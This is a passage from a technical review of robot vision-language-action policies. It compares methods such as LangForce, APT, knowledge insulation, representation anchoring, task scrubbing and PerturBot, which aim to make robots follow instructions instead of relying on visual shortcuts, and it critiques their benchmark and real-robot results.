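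SimplerEnv mainly tests known tasks in scenes that look new. Its four tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate, come from the BridgeData recordings, and each has its own set of objects. A policy could therefore work out the task from the objects alone, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that it follows instructions better. LangForce also scored higher than QwenGR00T on 24 simulated kitchen tasks in RoboCasa (52.6 against 47.8 per cent) and on LIBERO's Goal suite (99.4 against 97.4 per cent).

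The real-robot trials test the choice of object more directly. The robot learned to put green, blue and yellow blocks in a box from 100 demonstrations per colour, all with several blocks on the table. The results table shows the number of successes out of 30.

| Task | QwenGR00T | π0.5 | LangForce |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block of a known colour | 21 | 25 | 25 |
| Two blocks of known colours | 14 | 19 | 18 |
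| Three blocks of known colours | 9 | 13 | 14 |
| One block of a new colour, red | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Two blocks, new colour condition | 0 | 1 | 3 |

LangForce did better than QwenGR00T on the red block, but its lead over π0.5 could easily be due to chance. In a second experiment, the robot had to pick up an aubergine, pepper, carrot or cucumber after learning all four in the same scene. LangForce succeeded in 97 of 120 trials and QwenGR00T in 71. This difference is too large to be due to chance, but the counts do not separate wrong choices from failed grasps.

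The block demonstrations had several blocks on the table at once, so the scene did not reveal which one to take, and ordinary training already gave the policy a reason to use the instruction. If LangForce's advantage comes from better use of language, it therefore cannot be fully explained by training data in which the scene gives away the task.

### What the likelihood term may be doing

The formula for R refers to the demonstrated action a, but the implementation replaces a with the query states Q from the image-only order:

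R = log p(ℓ | v, Q) − log p(ℓ | v)

Lian and colleagues reason that Q carries action information. But these queries receive only the image, so they can represent only the actions it suggests and contain no further information about which one the demonstrator took. Someone who already knew the image and could use it perfectly would learn nothing more about the instruction from Q, so the two probabilities would be equal and R would be zero.

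In a real network R can still be positive, because the queries may present the image in a form that makes the words easier to predict. Training cannot raise R by making the second term worse, because Lian and colleagues treat that term as a constant when they compute gradients. Yu and Ye (2025) do the same in *LangForce.py*, a version of the training code. So the only effect of R on the weights is to make the network better at predicting the instruction from the image through the queries.

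Lian and colleagues warn that teaching a network to predict instructions from scenes can strengthen the visual shortcut, which their method is meant to discourage. When they tested such training on QwenGR00T without queries, it raised the SimplerEnv score by less than two points. The trained model could still produce fluent text, but it tended to answer unrelated questions with robot commands.

The LangForce loss could help in several other ways. It may train the queries to record which objects are present and what a person might ask for, which would help when the same queries later receive the instruction. It may also keep the backbone's language ability in use during robot training. After this training, LangForce could still hold a text conversation and solve a mathematics problem, while QwenGR00T produced gibberish. Training the action expert with and without the instruction may also give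 it more varied practice.

The ablations, in which Lian and colleagues removed parts of the method, show which parts raise the SimplerEnv score:

| Version | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| QwenGR00T | 55.2 |
| QwenGR00T trained to predict the instruction from the image | 56.9 |
| Queries only | 57.5 |
| Queries and both orders, without R | 61.3 |
| Queries, both orders and R, without the image-only action loss | 63.3 |
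| Full LangForce | 66.5 |

Adding R, which rewards the policy for using the instruction, raises success by 5.2 points. But one passage of the paper gives the full model's score as 63.5, which would reduce this gain to 2.2 points, and tripling the weight on R lowered success to 61.6 per cent. Even without R, adding the image-only branch gives 3.8 points over queries alone.

These comparisons do not show why R helps. One useful control would keep the queries and both orders but predict the instruction directly from the image. Another would calculate R from the demonstrated action, as the original formula requires. Both would need a test with instructions for different objects in the same scene, because SimplerEnv cannot distinguish better instruction following from better handling of unfamiliar images.

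The code of Yu and Ye also contains two features that the paper does not describe. It calculates R only on the words that are hardest to predict, up to 16 tokens, and it reduces R's weight when the image predicts the instruction badly. Lian and colleagues measured an average difficulty of 9.47 nats per token for LangForce on the Goal suite. With the default settings, an instruction of that difficulty would receive a weight of about 0.003, so R would have almost no effect. The reported experiments may have used other settings, though the training script on Lian and colleagues' model page specifies the same code version. The script also specifies 100,000 training steps on BridgeData, while the paper reports 50,000 steps on BridgeData and Fractal.

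### APT: training the action expert before adding language

APT keeps the two stages of BayesVLA but drops the separate grasping model. Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that because the action expert starts with random weights in ordinary VLA training, it learns to rely on the images, and its gradients then damage the backbone's language ability. They propose training the action expert on movement first.

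APT's full action expert has 20 attention layers. Stage 1 starts with only ten, which learn to predict movements from images while the backbone stays frozen. A mask stops both the action expert and the image tokens from attending to the instruction, so the image tokens cannot pass information about it to the action expert. Stage 2 adds a new layer after each of the original ten, removes the mask, and trains all 20 layers together. APT thus continues to train its prior in this stage, whereas BayesVLA freezes its own.

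Both stages take features from several depths of the backbone. The input to each layer after the first is

output of the previous layer + σ(w) × backbone features

where σ(w) is a learned number between 0 and 1. This gate lets the network control how strongly the backbone's features alter what the action expert has already learned. Pretraining draws on four large collections of real and simulated recordings, one of which has over 3,000 kinds of object instance and closely matched descriptions.

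The table shows success rates in per cent on the same pick-and-place benchmark as before. Each version except the last uses new layers in stage 2 or trains in a single stage.

| Version of APT | Does the action loss change the backbone? | Known objects | New objects | New containers | New objects and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | Yes | 88 | 56 | 66 | 34 |
| One stage | No | 90 | 58 | 40 | 40 |
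| Two stages | Yes | 98 | 84 | 92 | 58 |
| Two stages | No | 96 | 74 | 90 | 62 |
| Two stages, no new layers | No | 92 | 56 | 70 | 44 |

Two-stage training improved every score, whether or not the backbone was frozen. Comparing versions with and without it gives better evidence than a comparison with π0.5, because these versions share an architecture. But most of the benefit disappeared when Xu and colleagues pretrained all 20 layers and added none in stage 2. Evidently, the policy needs to learn to move first and then learn the instruction in new layers. Two-stage training also helped designs like π0 and GR00T, though it helped the π0 design less. In that design, backbone features enter every layer without a gate.

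Xu and colleagues also counted how often each policy followed the instruction, whether or not it completed the task. With new objects, APT followed it in 88 per cent of trials and π0.5 in 82 per cent. With new objects and new surroundings, APT followed it in 82 per cent and π0.5 in 62 per cent. APT's advantage in choosing the object was therefore largest when the instruction and the scene both changed.

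LIBERO-PRO separates the two kinds of change. These are average success rates in per cent over its four suites.

| Policy | Objects moved, same instruction | Different object requested, same scene |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 21 | 1 |
| LangForce | 7 | 21 |
| APT, backbone frozen | 20 | 18 |
| APT, backbone fine-tuned | 27 | 28 |

LangForce is much better than π0.5 at new requests but worse when the objects move. Xu and colleagues suggest that it relies too heavily on language and neglects visual cues. This would fit an instruction shortcut, because a loss that rewards using the instruction does not reward locating the object. APT improves on both tests, but the fine-tuned version still fails in nearly three quarters of trials. On LIBERO-Plus, where most changes do not alter the correct movement, APT scored 71.6 per cent overall but only 31.8 per cent after the camera moved.

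The real-robot trials compare APT with π0.5 after 30 demonstrations of each task. The new objects were grapes and a bottle, except in the clutter task, where grapes were the only new object.

| Task and condition | π0.5 | APT |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place: known objects | 27/30 | 29/30 |
| Pick and place: new objects | 11/20 | 17/20 |
| Pick and place: new objects and containers | 9/20 | 16/20 |
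| Pick and place: new objects, containers and backgrounds | 16/40 | 28/40 |
| Clutter: all conditions | 43/80 | 60/80 |

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the overall difference in ordinary picking and placing (90 against 63 successes out of 110, p = 0.00012) or the difference in the clutter task (p = 0.008). But the policies differed in their backbones, pretraining data and way of representing movements, so these trials do not isolate the effect of pretraining the action expert.

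Xu and colleagues also combined two known tasks in one instruction. The robot had to put an object in a box, close the box, and then put another object on a plate. APT succeeded in 13 of 20 trials and π0.5 in none, although both did well when given the tasks one at a time. In all 20 of its failures, π0.5 did the wrong task or used the wrong object, for instance by putting both objects in the box. This is a demanding test of following a new instruction, although all the objects were familiar.

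### A foundation or a habit

Xu and colleagues build on the vision-only prior, which they see as containing movements that are possible in a scene, and use the instruction to select one. Lian and colleagues see the prior as a default behaviour that the full policy must be trained to depart from. Fang and colleagues share Lian and colleagues' view, since they use the same factorisation and expect language to shift the prior towards the requested action. *LA4VLA* (2026) proposes the opposite preparation to APT, teaching the policy to connect language with actions before it receives any images.

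The disagreement is partly about what a prior contains. A network trained on images and actions to lift cups learns how to close a gripper around one, which is useful whatever the instruction. The same training may also teach it that people in this room lift cups and never spoons, which is harmful when someone asks for the spoon.

A policy without language cannot learn to ignore language, but it can learn other shortcuts. If the camera is always on the left when someone lifts the cup, stage 1 will teach the action expert to lift the cup when it receives the left-hand view, however many image-action pairs it trains on. Xu and colleagues (2026) nevertheless conclude that stage 1 carries no risk of shortcut learning, because each image has its own action and they therefore consider the pairs balanced. BayesVLA's grasping model avoids such shortcuts because its training data did not consist of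 tasks, whereas its post-contact prior and APT's action expert both learned from demonstrations.

An experiment with four cans shows what a good prior can look like. When told to move any can to a bowl, a version of APT trained in one stage chose the red can 61 per cent of the time and the black one 36 per cent. The stage 1 policy and the full APT each chose all four cans at least some of the time. The two-stage policy thus kept more choices available, as the example with the even prior requires. When the instruction named a particular can, both the one-stage and two-stage policies shifted towards it, so the one-stage policy still responded to language despite its uneven default.

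LangForce's ablation gives some support to the foundation view. Training its action expert to predict movements from the image alone raised success from 63.3 to 66.5 per cent, although its developers regard that prediction as the source of the shortcut. They kept the image-only action loss from changing the backbone, so the action expert could learn the movements without the backbone learning to choose tasks from the scene.

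Researchers could test the two views directly by planting a cue. They could pretrain one action expert on scenes where the camera always matches the task and another on scenes where it does not, then give both the same language training and run crossed tests. If the first policy followed the camera more often than the second, it would have carried a shortcut over from the vision-only stage. Neither group has run this experiment.

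## Trials of policies that protect pretrained vision

APT trains its action expert first, partly to keep an untrained expert from damaging the backbone. Other groups treat this damage as the main problem. They argue that ordinary fine-tuning on robot data weakens the backbone's link between words and objects. A policy that can no longer find the cup from the word "cup" has to use other cues to lower its training loss, such as the look of the scene or a remembered place. Physical Intelligence's *VLAs that Train Fast, Run Fast, and Generalize Better* (2025) similarly hypothesizes that error signals from the action expert disrupt the backbone's processing of language, and that the model then learns other correlations first.

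If this is right, protecting the backbone should reduce shortcuts even when the training recordings stay the same.

### How much fine-tuning erases

Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2026) compared OpenVLA with PrismaticVLM, the vision-language model from which it was fine-tuned, in *Don't Blind Your VLA*. OpenVLA had to put a carrot on the board that showed a requested symbol. PrismaticVLM was given pictures of the same scenes and had to say whether the requested board was there and on which side. For traffic signs, PrismaticVLM's success rate was 48 per cent and OpenVLA's was 29 per cent. For weather symbols, the rates were 61 and 32 per cent, but for colours both models scored 69 per cent. Kachaev and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning erases concepts that are missing from robot recordings.

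The comparison does not establish forgetting, because one model answered in words and the other had to act. A policy that recognised the sign but repeated a movement from its training would fail in the same way.

Tests without a robot give very different estimates of how much fine-tuning damages pretrained vision. When Kachaev and colleagues trained a linear classifier on OpenVLA's visual features, its accuracy on ImageNet pictures was 79.9 per cent before ordinary fine-tuning on a new task and 77.5 per cent afterwards. Dalal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*, found that another backbone lost 94 per cent of its original accuracy on questions about pictures within 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. A network may lose the ability to phrase answers long before its visual features deteriorate. Neither test measures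 whether the network can still match an object's name to the object, which Zhang and colleagues tested in π0.5 by measuring attention.

### A frozen encoder beside a trainable one

Grover, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations*, use two visual encoders. One stays frozen and the other learns from robot data. The policy receives both outputs for each image o:

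z = [φ_frozen(o) ‖ φ_train(o)]

where ‖ means that one list of numbers follows the other. OpenVLA already has two encoders, so the researchers freeze one of them. π0 has only one, so they copy it and freeze the copy. The pretrained visual features therefore remain available throughout training, but the policy does not have to use them. The layers that combine words with image patches can still change.

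The full recipe also writes each movement as a string of digits, such as "0.0312", and fills half of every training batch with images and text instead of robot data. The table gives percentage success rates in SimplerEnv. The first two columns are averages over four tasks. Each task had 300 episodes in scenes that looked like the training data. The altered scenes had new backgrounds, textures, lighting, camera positions and distracting objects. The last two columns show success with the original instructions and then with reworded ones.

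| Policy | Familiar look | Altered scenes | Pick up a can | Move one object near another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 35.0 | 52.4 | 36.7 → 12.1 | 60.0 → 42.1 |
| OpenVLA with digit strings and web data | 78.2 | 73.1 | 78.3 → 62.5 | 80.3 → 82.1 |
| The same with a frozen encoder | 78.5 | 76.6 | 90.3 → 84.5 | 77.6 → 78.2 |
| π0, trained on varied wordings | 62.6 | 53.2 | 84.3 → 42.2 | 78.5 → 58.2 |
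| π0 with the full recipe | 69.2 | 59.9 | 83.4 → 55.4 | 84.7 → 63.3 |

Comparing the second and third rows shows the effect of freezing the encoder. It added 3.5 points in altered scenes, but only 0.2 in a separate test with the background removed. With new wording, it raised the result on the can task by 22 points and lowered the result on the other task by 4. Most of the recipe's benefit therefore came from the digit strings and the web data.

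The full recipe improved π0's performance but did not make the policy more robust to new scenes. Success fell by about nine points in the altered scenes with or without the recipe. Ordinary OpenVLA did better in the altered scenes than in the familiar ones, so its results are not evidence that new surroundings cause failure.

On a real robot, Grover and colleagues ran 12 tasks with 25 trials each. The full recipe raised OpenVLA's successes from 32 to 75 out of 300 and π0's from 28 to 90. Two of the tasks asked for a carrot or a knife, first with only that object present and then with both. Adding the other object reduced ordinary OpenVLA's successes from 17 to 8 out of 50 and ordinary π0's from 10 to 5. With the full recipe, the drops were proportionally smaller, from 31 to 21 for OpenVLA and from 20 to 16 for π0. This suggests that the recipe helped the policies choose the requested object,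 but the experiment did not test the frozen encoder separately.

### Blocking the action expert's gradients

Networks learn by passing an error signal, the gradient, backwards through their layers and using it to adjust each weight. In π0, the gradient from the action expert's error also changes the backbone. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) block this part of the gradient, a method they call knowledge insulation.

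The block sits in the attention layers, where action tokens draw on the backbone. Their attention output is

E_a = P_ab sg(V_b) + P_aa V_a

V_b and V_a hold the information from the backbone's tokens and the action tokens, and P_ab and P_aa are the attention weights on each. The stop-gradient operator, sg, passes V_b forwards unchanged but sends no error signal back. A second stop-gradient does the same for the backbone's contribution to the attention weights. The action expert can therefore use everything in the backbone without altering it.

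The backbone still has to learn about robot control, so it learns to predict the same movements as discrete tokens. It also learns to answer questions about web images. The discrete and continuous actions cannot attend to each other. When the robot is operating, only the action expert produces movements.

This arrangement changes the kind of error signal that reaches the backbone but not the statistics of the recordings. If the camera angle determines the task in them, the backbone can predict the action tokens from it, and the action expert can learn the same shortcut.

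Driess and colleagues ran ten episodes per task for each policy. In one test, a robot in an unfamiliar room had to open a drawer, put away three objects and close the drawer. The insulated policy completed more of the task than the same policy without gradient blocking, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049). The test combined a new scene with instructions and difficult handling, so it does not show which of these insulation helped with. On tabletop tasks with unfamiliar surroundings and objects, the insulated policy scored 0.55 and π0 scored 0.49, each with an uncertainty of 0.09, so the difference could be due to chance.

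Driess and colleagues measured instruction following by how often the robot attempted the requested task. The insulated model did better than π0 and than a model trained jointly without web data, in which the action expert's gradients still reached the backbone. But the jointly trained model also followed instructions well when its training included web data, which mattered most when the robot had to pick up objects absent from its robot recordings. Some of π0's disadvantage may also reflect slow learning, since on one task it needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach similar performance.

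π0-FAST followed instructions well too, although it learned from robot data alone and had no gradient blocking. Driess and colleagues therefore blame the gradients from newly added, randomly initialised parts, not robot data as such. But following instructions in these tests does not guarantee grounding. In Zhang and colleagues' LIBERO test, π0-FAST almost always went to a moved object's old place.

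Driess and colleagues acknowledge that their policy still sometimes ignores instructions, and they think correlations in the training data probably cause this.

### Keeping features close to a frozen model

Kachaev and colleagues let the whole policy learn but penalise visual features that drift away from those of a frozen teacher. The teacher is C-RADIOv3, a separate vision model, not OpenVLA's original backbone. The training loss is

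L = L_action − λ × average of cos(P(h_j), z_j)

Here h_j is the state of image patch j in a middle layer of the backbone, z_j is the teacher's output for the same patch, and cos is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. P is a fixed network that converts h_j to the teacher's format. If P were trained, it could match the teacher's output by itself and leave the backbone's features unchanged. Kachaev and colleagues got the best results with λ = 0.2.

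The teacher never receives the instruction, so alignment can help the backbone represent a cup clearly, but it does not directly preserve the link between the cup and its name.

The researchers fine-tuned OpenVLA on 1,400 simulated demonstrations and tested each version with 128 random seeds. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Change | Ordinary fine-tuning | Aligned | Frozen visual encoder |
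|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded instruction | 74 | 83 | 5 |
| New object | 49 | 61 | 3 |
| New receptacle | 73 | 75 | 3 |
| Image noise and new textures, average of five tests | 66 | 72 | 2 |
| New starting positions | 43 | 58 | 3 |
| New starting pose of the robot | 34 | 38 | 3 |
| Object moved during the episode | 23 | 20 | 4 |

Alignment helped with reworded instructions and with most changes to the scene, but not when an object moved during the episode. If each seed is one episode, each score has an uncertainty of about four points from chance alone, so the smallest gains are unreliable.

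The gains may reflect better learning in general, since alignment also raised OpenVLA's success on the familiar tasks of LIBERO's Long suite from 76.8 to 89.4 per cent. On the carrot and symbol test, it improved results for colours and shapes but barely changed them for traffic signs and weather symbols, so it did not restore most of the knowledge that OpenVLA appeared to have lost.

Dalal and colleagues preserve more of the original network. They keep a frozen copy of the pretrained backbone and penalise the squared difference between its states and those of the backbone being trained. This penalty, called anchoring, applies to image and text tokens in every layer. Their full method, Anchor-Align, also trains the backbone to name the direction of the next movement, such as "left" or "up".

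They compared several kinds of protection on the same base policy, VLA-Adapter, including their own version of knowledge insulation and the method of *MAPS* (2025), which limits how far weights move from their pretrained values, most strictly in the vision layers. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Training | Reworded instruction (LIBERO-PRO) | Objects moved (LIBERO-PRO) | New background (LIBERO-Plus) | All changes (LIBERO-Plus) |
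|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.1 | 2.3 | 90.7 | 85.1 |
| Frozen backbone | 56.0 | 0.0 | 70.9 | 59.9 |
| Knowledge insulation with web data | 53.6 | 0.0 | 93.8 | 72.4 |
| MAPS | 93.0 | 11.6 | 97.3 | 86.3 |
| Anchor-Align | 97.0 | 22.6 | 99.6 | 90.3 |

Ordinary fine-tuning destroyed most of the backbone's ability to answer questions, but the resulting policy still handled over 90 per cent of the reworded instructions. The policy with a frozen backbone kept all of that ability and did much worse. Retaining knowledge is therefore not enough unless the rest of the policy can use it. The poor result for insulation conflicts with Driess and colleagues' findings, but this version used a much smaller backbone and far less varied robot data than theirs.

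Anchor-Align raised success on moved objects from 2.3 to 22.6 per cent, but it still failed in more than three quarters of those trials. Anchoring produced only part of the overall gain. Anchoring alone raised the LIBERO-PRO average from 61.0 to 68.1, the direction words alone raised it to 65.9, and the two together to 71.9.

Dalal and colleagues also ran 20 real-robot trials per condition. On two tasks with rearranged objects, successes rose from 21 to 37 out of 80 for two base policies combined. In a cluttered scene where the instruction named one of three objects, success rose from 40 to 85 per cent with VLA-Adapter and from 45 to 70 per cent with another policy, StarVLA.

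### Freezing and reworded instructions

Freezing the backbone protects pretrained vision most completely, but in *LIBERO-Para*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that it made reworded instructions harder to follow. Their benchmark has 4,092 rewordings of the ten Goal tasks. When they fine-tuned all of π0.5, the policy lost about a quarter of its successes on the reworded instructions, falling from 97.6 to 71.4 per cent. When they froze the backbone and trained only the action expert, it lost half, falling from 78.6 to 39.1 per cent.

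A frozen backbone may still represent "stove" and "hob" as similar, but an action expert trained on only ten sentences may not treat them as the same request. Kim and colleagues found that new names for objects caused more failures than new ways of phrasing the action. This is only one comparison, and the lower score on the original instructions shows that the action expert had difficulty controlling the robot from frozen features even when the wording was unchanged.

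Other results depend on which part stays frozen. In *MAPS*, freezing vision components generally gave better results, while freezing the language layers reduced success on SimplerEnv almost to zero. But Kachaev and colleagues found that freezing the visual encoder was disastrous. OTTER and w²VLA both work with frozen encoders because they train other parts to interpret the features.

A policy can also cope with new wording without a large backbone. *CoBoVLA* (2026) describes a policy with 0.25 billion parameters that passes language to the action part through discrete codes. The policy succeeded in 91.4 per cent of trials on the original Goal tasks and 81.1 per cent on LIBERO-Para, a smaller drop than any of the seven policies Kim and colleagues tested showed.

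These scores do not predict how a policy will handle new scenes. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) reports that the model with the best LIBERO-Plus average came fourth on LIBERO-Para. Scores can differ widely even between two tests of rewording. VLA-Adapter scored 91.1 per cent on LIBERO-PRO's reworded instructions in Dalal and colleagues' trials but 46.3 per cent on LIBERO-Para.

### Forgetting or a shortcut

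Forgetting means that the network has lost the link between a name and an object. In shortcut learning, the link may survive, but other cues determine the robot's movement. Each can lead to the other, because a policy without the link has to rely on other cues, and training doesn't reinforce the link if the policy succeeds without it.

One of Dalal and colleagues' real-robot tests shows how hard it is to distinguish a loss of pretrained knowledge from a learned shortcut. They trained StarVLA only to put a green mug on a plate, then asked for a pink mug and rearranged the objects. After ordinary fine-tuning, the policy took the green mug in 90 per cent of trials. They conclude that training had erased the backbone's grasp of colour. But every training instruction named the green mug, so the policy could also have learned to take that mug without using the colour word.

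With Anchor-Align, StarVLA picked up the pink mug in every trial but put it on the plate in only 40 per cent. The recordings were the same, so they did not make the shortcut inevitable. Anchor-Align both preserves the backbone's states and trains it to connect language with movement, so this test cannot show which made the difference.

Across the single-arm trials, Anchor-Align reduced failures in which the arm approached the wrong object from 10 to 1, but failures in which it ignored the scene and repeated a training movement fell only from 15 to 9. Protecting pretrained vision may therefore do more to help a policy identify the right object than to stop it from repeating movements from training.

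Forgetting cannot explain every case in which a policy returns to an object's old location. The frozen version of VLA-Adapter could not have forgotten anything during robot training, yet it never succeeded after objects moved. π0.5 usually returned to old locations even though it could still match most names to objects. Blocking the instruction's direct pathway helped it reach moved objects without restoring any knowledge. Tsagkas and colleagues found with OTTER that frozen vision does not prevent the object-skill shortcut either.

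Changing the data can also correct a failure that looks like forgetting. *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion* (2026) tested a policy trained on the Spatial suite, where the bowl always goes on the plate. When the instruction named another destination, the policy still put the bowl on the plate in 196 of 200 trials. The researchers then fine-tuned it on Goal demonstrations, varying the share of demonstrations in the three bowl tasks in which the named destination changed along with the movement. The policy followed the named destination in 16 to 19 per cent of episodes when that share was zero, 72 to 76 per cent when it was a quarter, and 90 to 95 per cent when it was all of them. The policy may have relearned some of the words, but only when they helped predict the movement in the demonstrations.

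Protecting the backbone is therefore not enough to prevent shortcuts. Policies can also follow instructions without it, as π0-FAST and policies trained jointly with web data did without gradient blocking. APT even did better on LIBERO-PRO when the action loss could change its backbone. Reaching an object in a new place seems to require a working link between its name and its appearance, because π0.5 never reached a moved object once Zhang and colleagues had closed the grounding pathway. Protection can help preserve that link, but varied training data may also preserve or restore it.

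## Trials of remedies that keep the architecture

π0.5 can keep the link between a name and its object and still send the arm to the object's old place. Several groups try to correct such failures without redesigning the network. Some change the training, so that the shortcut becomes harder to learn or less useful. Others leave the trained weights alone and combine several of the policy's own predictions while the robot runs. When a remedy of this kind works, the original architecture was capable of the behaviour, and the fault lay in the training or in how the policy generated its actions.

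### Task scrubbing

Gerigk and colleagues developed task scrubbing for their experiments with planted cues. During training, they attach a small classifier that receives the average of the visual tokens from all cameras, before these tokens enter the backbone, and predicts which task the recording shows. The total loss is

L = L_action + w L_task

where L_task is the classifier's error and w is a weight. The classifier learns to reduce L_task in the usual way. Between the classifier and the visual tokens, however, a gradient-reversal layer flips the sign of the error signal, so the weights that produce the tokens change in the direction that increases L_task.

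In the laboratory with the cup and the spoon, the classifier would first learn that a left-hand view means the cup. The vision layers would then change how they represent the two views until this rule failed. The classifier would adapt, and the vision layers would change again. The instruction keeps the same meaning throughout, so the rest of the policy can identify the task more consistently from the words than from the images.

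The robot can run without the classifier. The method requires trainable weights in the visual part of the network, but SmolVLA normally freezes these, so Gerigk and colleagues add a small trainable adapter to SmolVLA and its variants. The adapter's output is initially zero.

The table shows percentages without and with scrubbing, averaged over three training runs. As before, the LIBERO figures are for the largest camera difference, and the planted cue in RoboTwin is the background colour.

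| Policy | LIBERO: crossed success | LIBERO: shortcut rate | LIBERO: familiar success | RoboTwin: crossed success | RoboTwin: shortcut rate | RoboTwin: familiar success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10 → 73 | 0 → 0 | 62 → 74 | 5 → 86 | 0 → 0 | 98 → 95 |
| SmolVLA-VLM | 4 → 64 | 17 → 0 | 34 → 66 | 0 → 45 | 100 → 0 | 95 → 50 |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 4 → 64 | 45 → 0 | 37 → 66 | 0 → 83 | 100 → 0 | 90 → 89 |
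| MiniVLA | 0 → 26 | 100 → 0 | 50 → 44 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| π0 | 0 → 48 | 99 → 0 | 70 → 69 | 0 → 62 | 100 → 0 | 94 → 85 |
| π0.5 | 0 → 28 | 100 → 28 | 66 → 45 | 0 → 39 | 100 → 39 | 97 → 57 |

π0 stopped following the camera on LIBERO and lost almost nothing on familiar combinations. With π0.5, scrubbing worked in only two of the three LIBERO training runs. In the third, the policy still took the shortcut about 90 per cent of the time.

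SmolVLA improved greatly even though it had never taken the shortcut, so scrubbing also made its movements less dependent on the cue. Part of the gain might come from the adapter, but Gerigk and colleagues do not report results with the adapter alone.

The large losses on familiar tasks, such as π0.5's fall from 97 to 57 per cent in RoboTwin, may occur because the reversed gradient works against every visual sign of the task, including those the robot needs. For example, an image of the arm already carrying the cube to the left reveals the task, but the policy has to see where the arm is to finish the movement.

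On the real two-armed robot, cup colour and a towel in the background both indicated the task in training. With both cues swapped, scrubbing raised SmolVLA-V1's success from 0 to 100 per cent and lowered its shortcut rate from 100 per cent to 0. SmolVLA's success rose from 47.5 to 92.5 per cent. Both policies still succeeded in 97.5 per cent of familiar trials. Each result again comes from a single training run.

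Gerigk and colleagues chose the weight w by running the crossed tests, with one training run for each candidate value. The best values ranged from 0.175 to 12, depending on the policy and the simulator. A laboratory that does not know which cue its policy has learned cannot run such a test, and they acknowledge that nobody has a reliable way to choose w from familiar tasks alone. The real-robot trials are stronger evidence here because they reused the values of w from LIBERO. But SmolVLA-V1 needed a value of 1 in LIBERO and 0.175 in RoboTwin, so a value chosen for one set-up may not work in another. The method also needs a task label for every recording.

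### Why a penalty on attention is not enough

The probes described earlier showed that scrubbing does not erase the cue. The classifier's accuracy fell to chance or below during training, but with two tasks, accuracy below chance still indicates that information remains, since reversing every answer would make most of them right. Scrubbing changed how the policy used this information.

Gerigk and colleagues tracked this change with a measure they call language share. They switched the instruction while holding the image fixed and measured how far the action states moved along the line between the two tasks. They then did the same for the visual cue while holding the instruction fixed. If switching the instruction moves the states by 6 units and switching the cue moves them by 2, the language share is 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75. The language share rose sharply during training with scrubbing, but in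 ordinary training it rose too little or fell.

The penalty on attention to images, mentioned earlier, is a more direct way to raise the language share. It adds to the loss the average attention from action tokens to image tokens. It worked fairly well for SmolVLA, whose crossed success reached 67 per cent, compared with 73 per cent with scrubbing. It failed for the π models, despite their high language share. π0 still took the shortcut in 68 per cent of crossed tests and succeeded in only 3 per cent, while π0.5 took the shortcut in 79 per cent and never succeeded.

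Attention weights are an incomplete measure of what passes through a network, because a token with a small weight can still contribute a large vector. Visual information can also reach the action tokens through the instruction tokens, which in π0.5, as Zhang and colleagues point out, have already attended to the images. The language share is also limited, since the researchers calculate it only for the first image of each episode.

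### Removing or altering what the cameras show

Another approach is to withhold the input that carries the cue. According to Gerigk and colleagues, AC-VLA drops the wrist camera's images while the gripper is closed. This keeps some of the information that other tasks may need and that dropping the images permanently would remove. It does not remove cues in the main camera's view.

In *PerturBot*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) keep every camera and alter the training recordings to address three failures. In the first, salience capture, an object held near the wrist camera diverts the arm from the requested object. The second, noun lock-in, is their name for the object-skill shortcut. In the third, motor inertia, the arm lifts even when the gripper has closed on nothing, because in successful demonstrations a lift always follows the gripper closing.

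Their analysis extends the earlier limit on what a policy can gain from the instruction. Let d be a decision, e the evidence that should settle it and s the shortcut cue. Then

I(d; e | s) = I(d; e) − R

where R is the information about the decision that the cue duplicates. The left-hand side is what the evidence adds for a policy that already uses the cue. One can raise it by making the cue less informative, which lowers R, or by making the evidence more informative. But I(d; e) can never exceed H(d), the uncertainty about the decision. If every closing of the gripper in the recordings leads to a lift, H(d) is zero, and only recordings in which something else happens can help.

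PerturBot makes three changes to the training data:

- It inserts a plausible distracting object into the wrist camera's images, away from the path of the grasp, so that the recorded movement remains correct.
- A vision-language model divides each recording into short steps and describes them in detail, for instance by naming the colour of a mug and the part that the hand grasps.
- It adds recordings of random movements and failed attempts, with new labels for what the robot actually does, such as moving the empty gripper left and opening it.

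The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 with each combination of these changes and tested it on a real robot in 50 stored layouts of objects and containers. They also ran 50 trials designed to provoke salience capture and 50 to provoke motor inertia. The figures are percentages.

| Training data | Success in the 50 layouts | Salience capture | Motor inertia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42 | 68 | 82 |
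| With image noise and dropout | 44 | 60 | 82 |
| With distracting objects | 52 | 36 | 80 |
| With detailed captions | 54 | 62 | 78 |
| With added segments | 56 | 64 | 44 |
| With all three changes | 84 | 20 | 24 |

The distracting objects mainly reduced salience capture and the added segments mainly reduced motor inertia, which is good evidence that each change works for the intended reason. Each score is uncertain by about 14 points, so chance could explain the gains in overall success from single changes, but not the gain from all three together. The 50 layouts do not separate new instructions from new scenes, so the 84 per cent score does not show which the policy handles better.

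For noun lock-in, the main results include no failure rate, only an offline measure called GroundFscore. It combines S, the share of a required change in the action that the policy makes when the input calls for one, with R′, the size of the policy's response to edits that should make no difference:

GF = 2S(1 − R′) / (S + 1 − R′)

If a policy makes half of each required change, and its action shifts by a fifth of the normal action when it should stay the same, it scores 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 / 1.3 ≈ 0.62. A policy that ignores its input makes none of the required changes, so S is zero and so is its score. PerturBot raised the score for edits to the instruction from 0.24 to 0.57. But the example edit that Liu and colleagues give changes the object, and a test of the object-skill shortcut would have to change the skill. They also point out that a new caption cannot turn a recorded grasp into a demonstration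 of pushing.

### Training the policy to predict a future without the background

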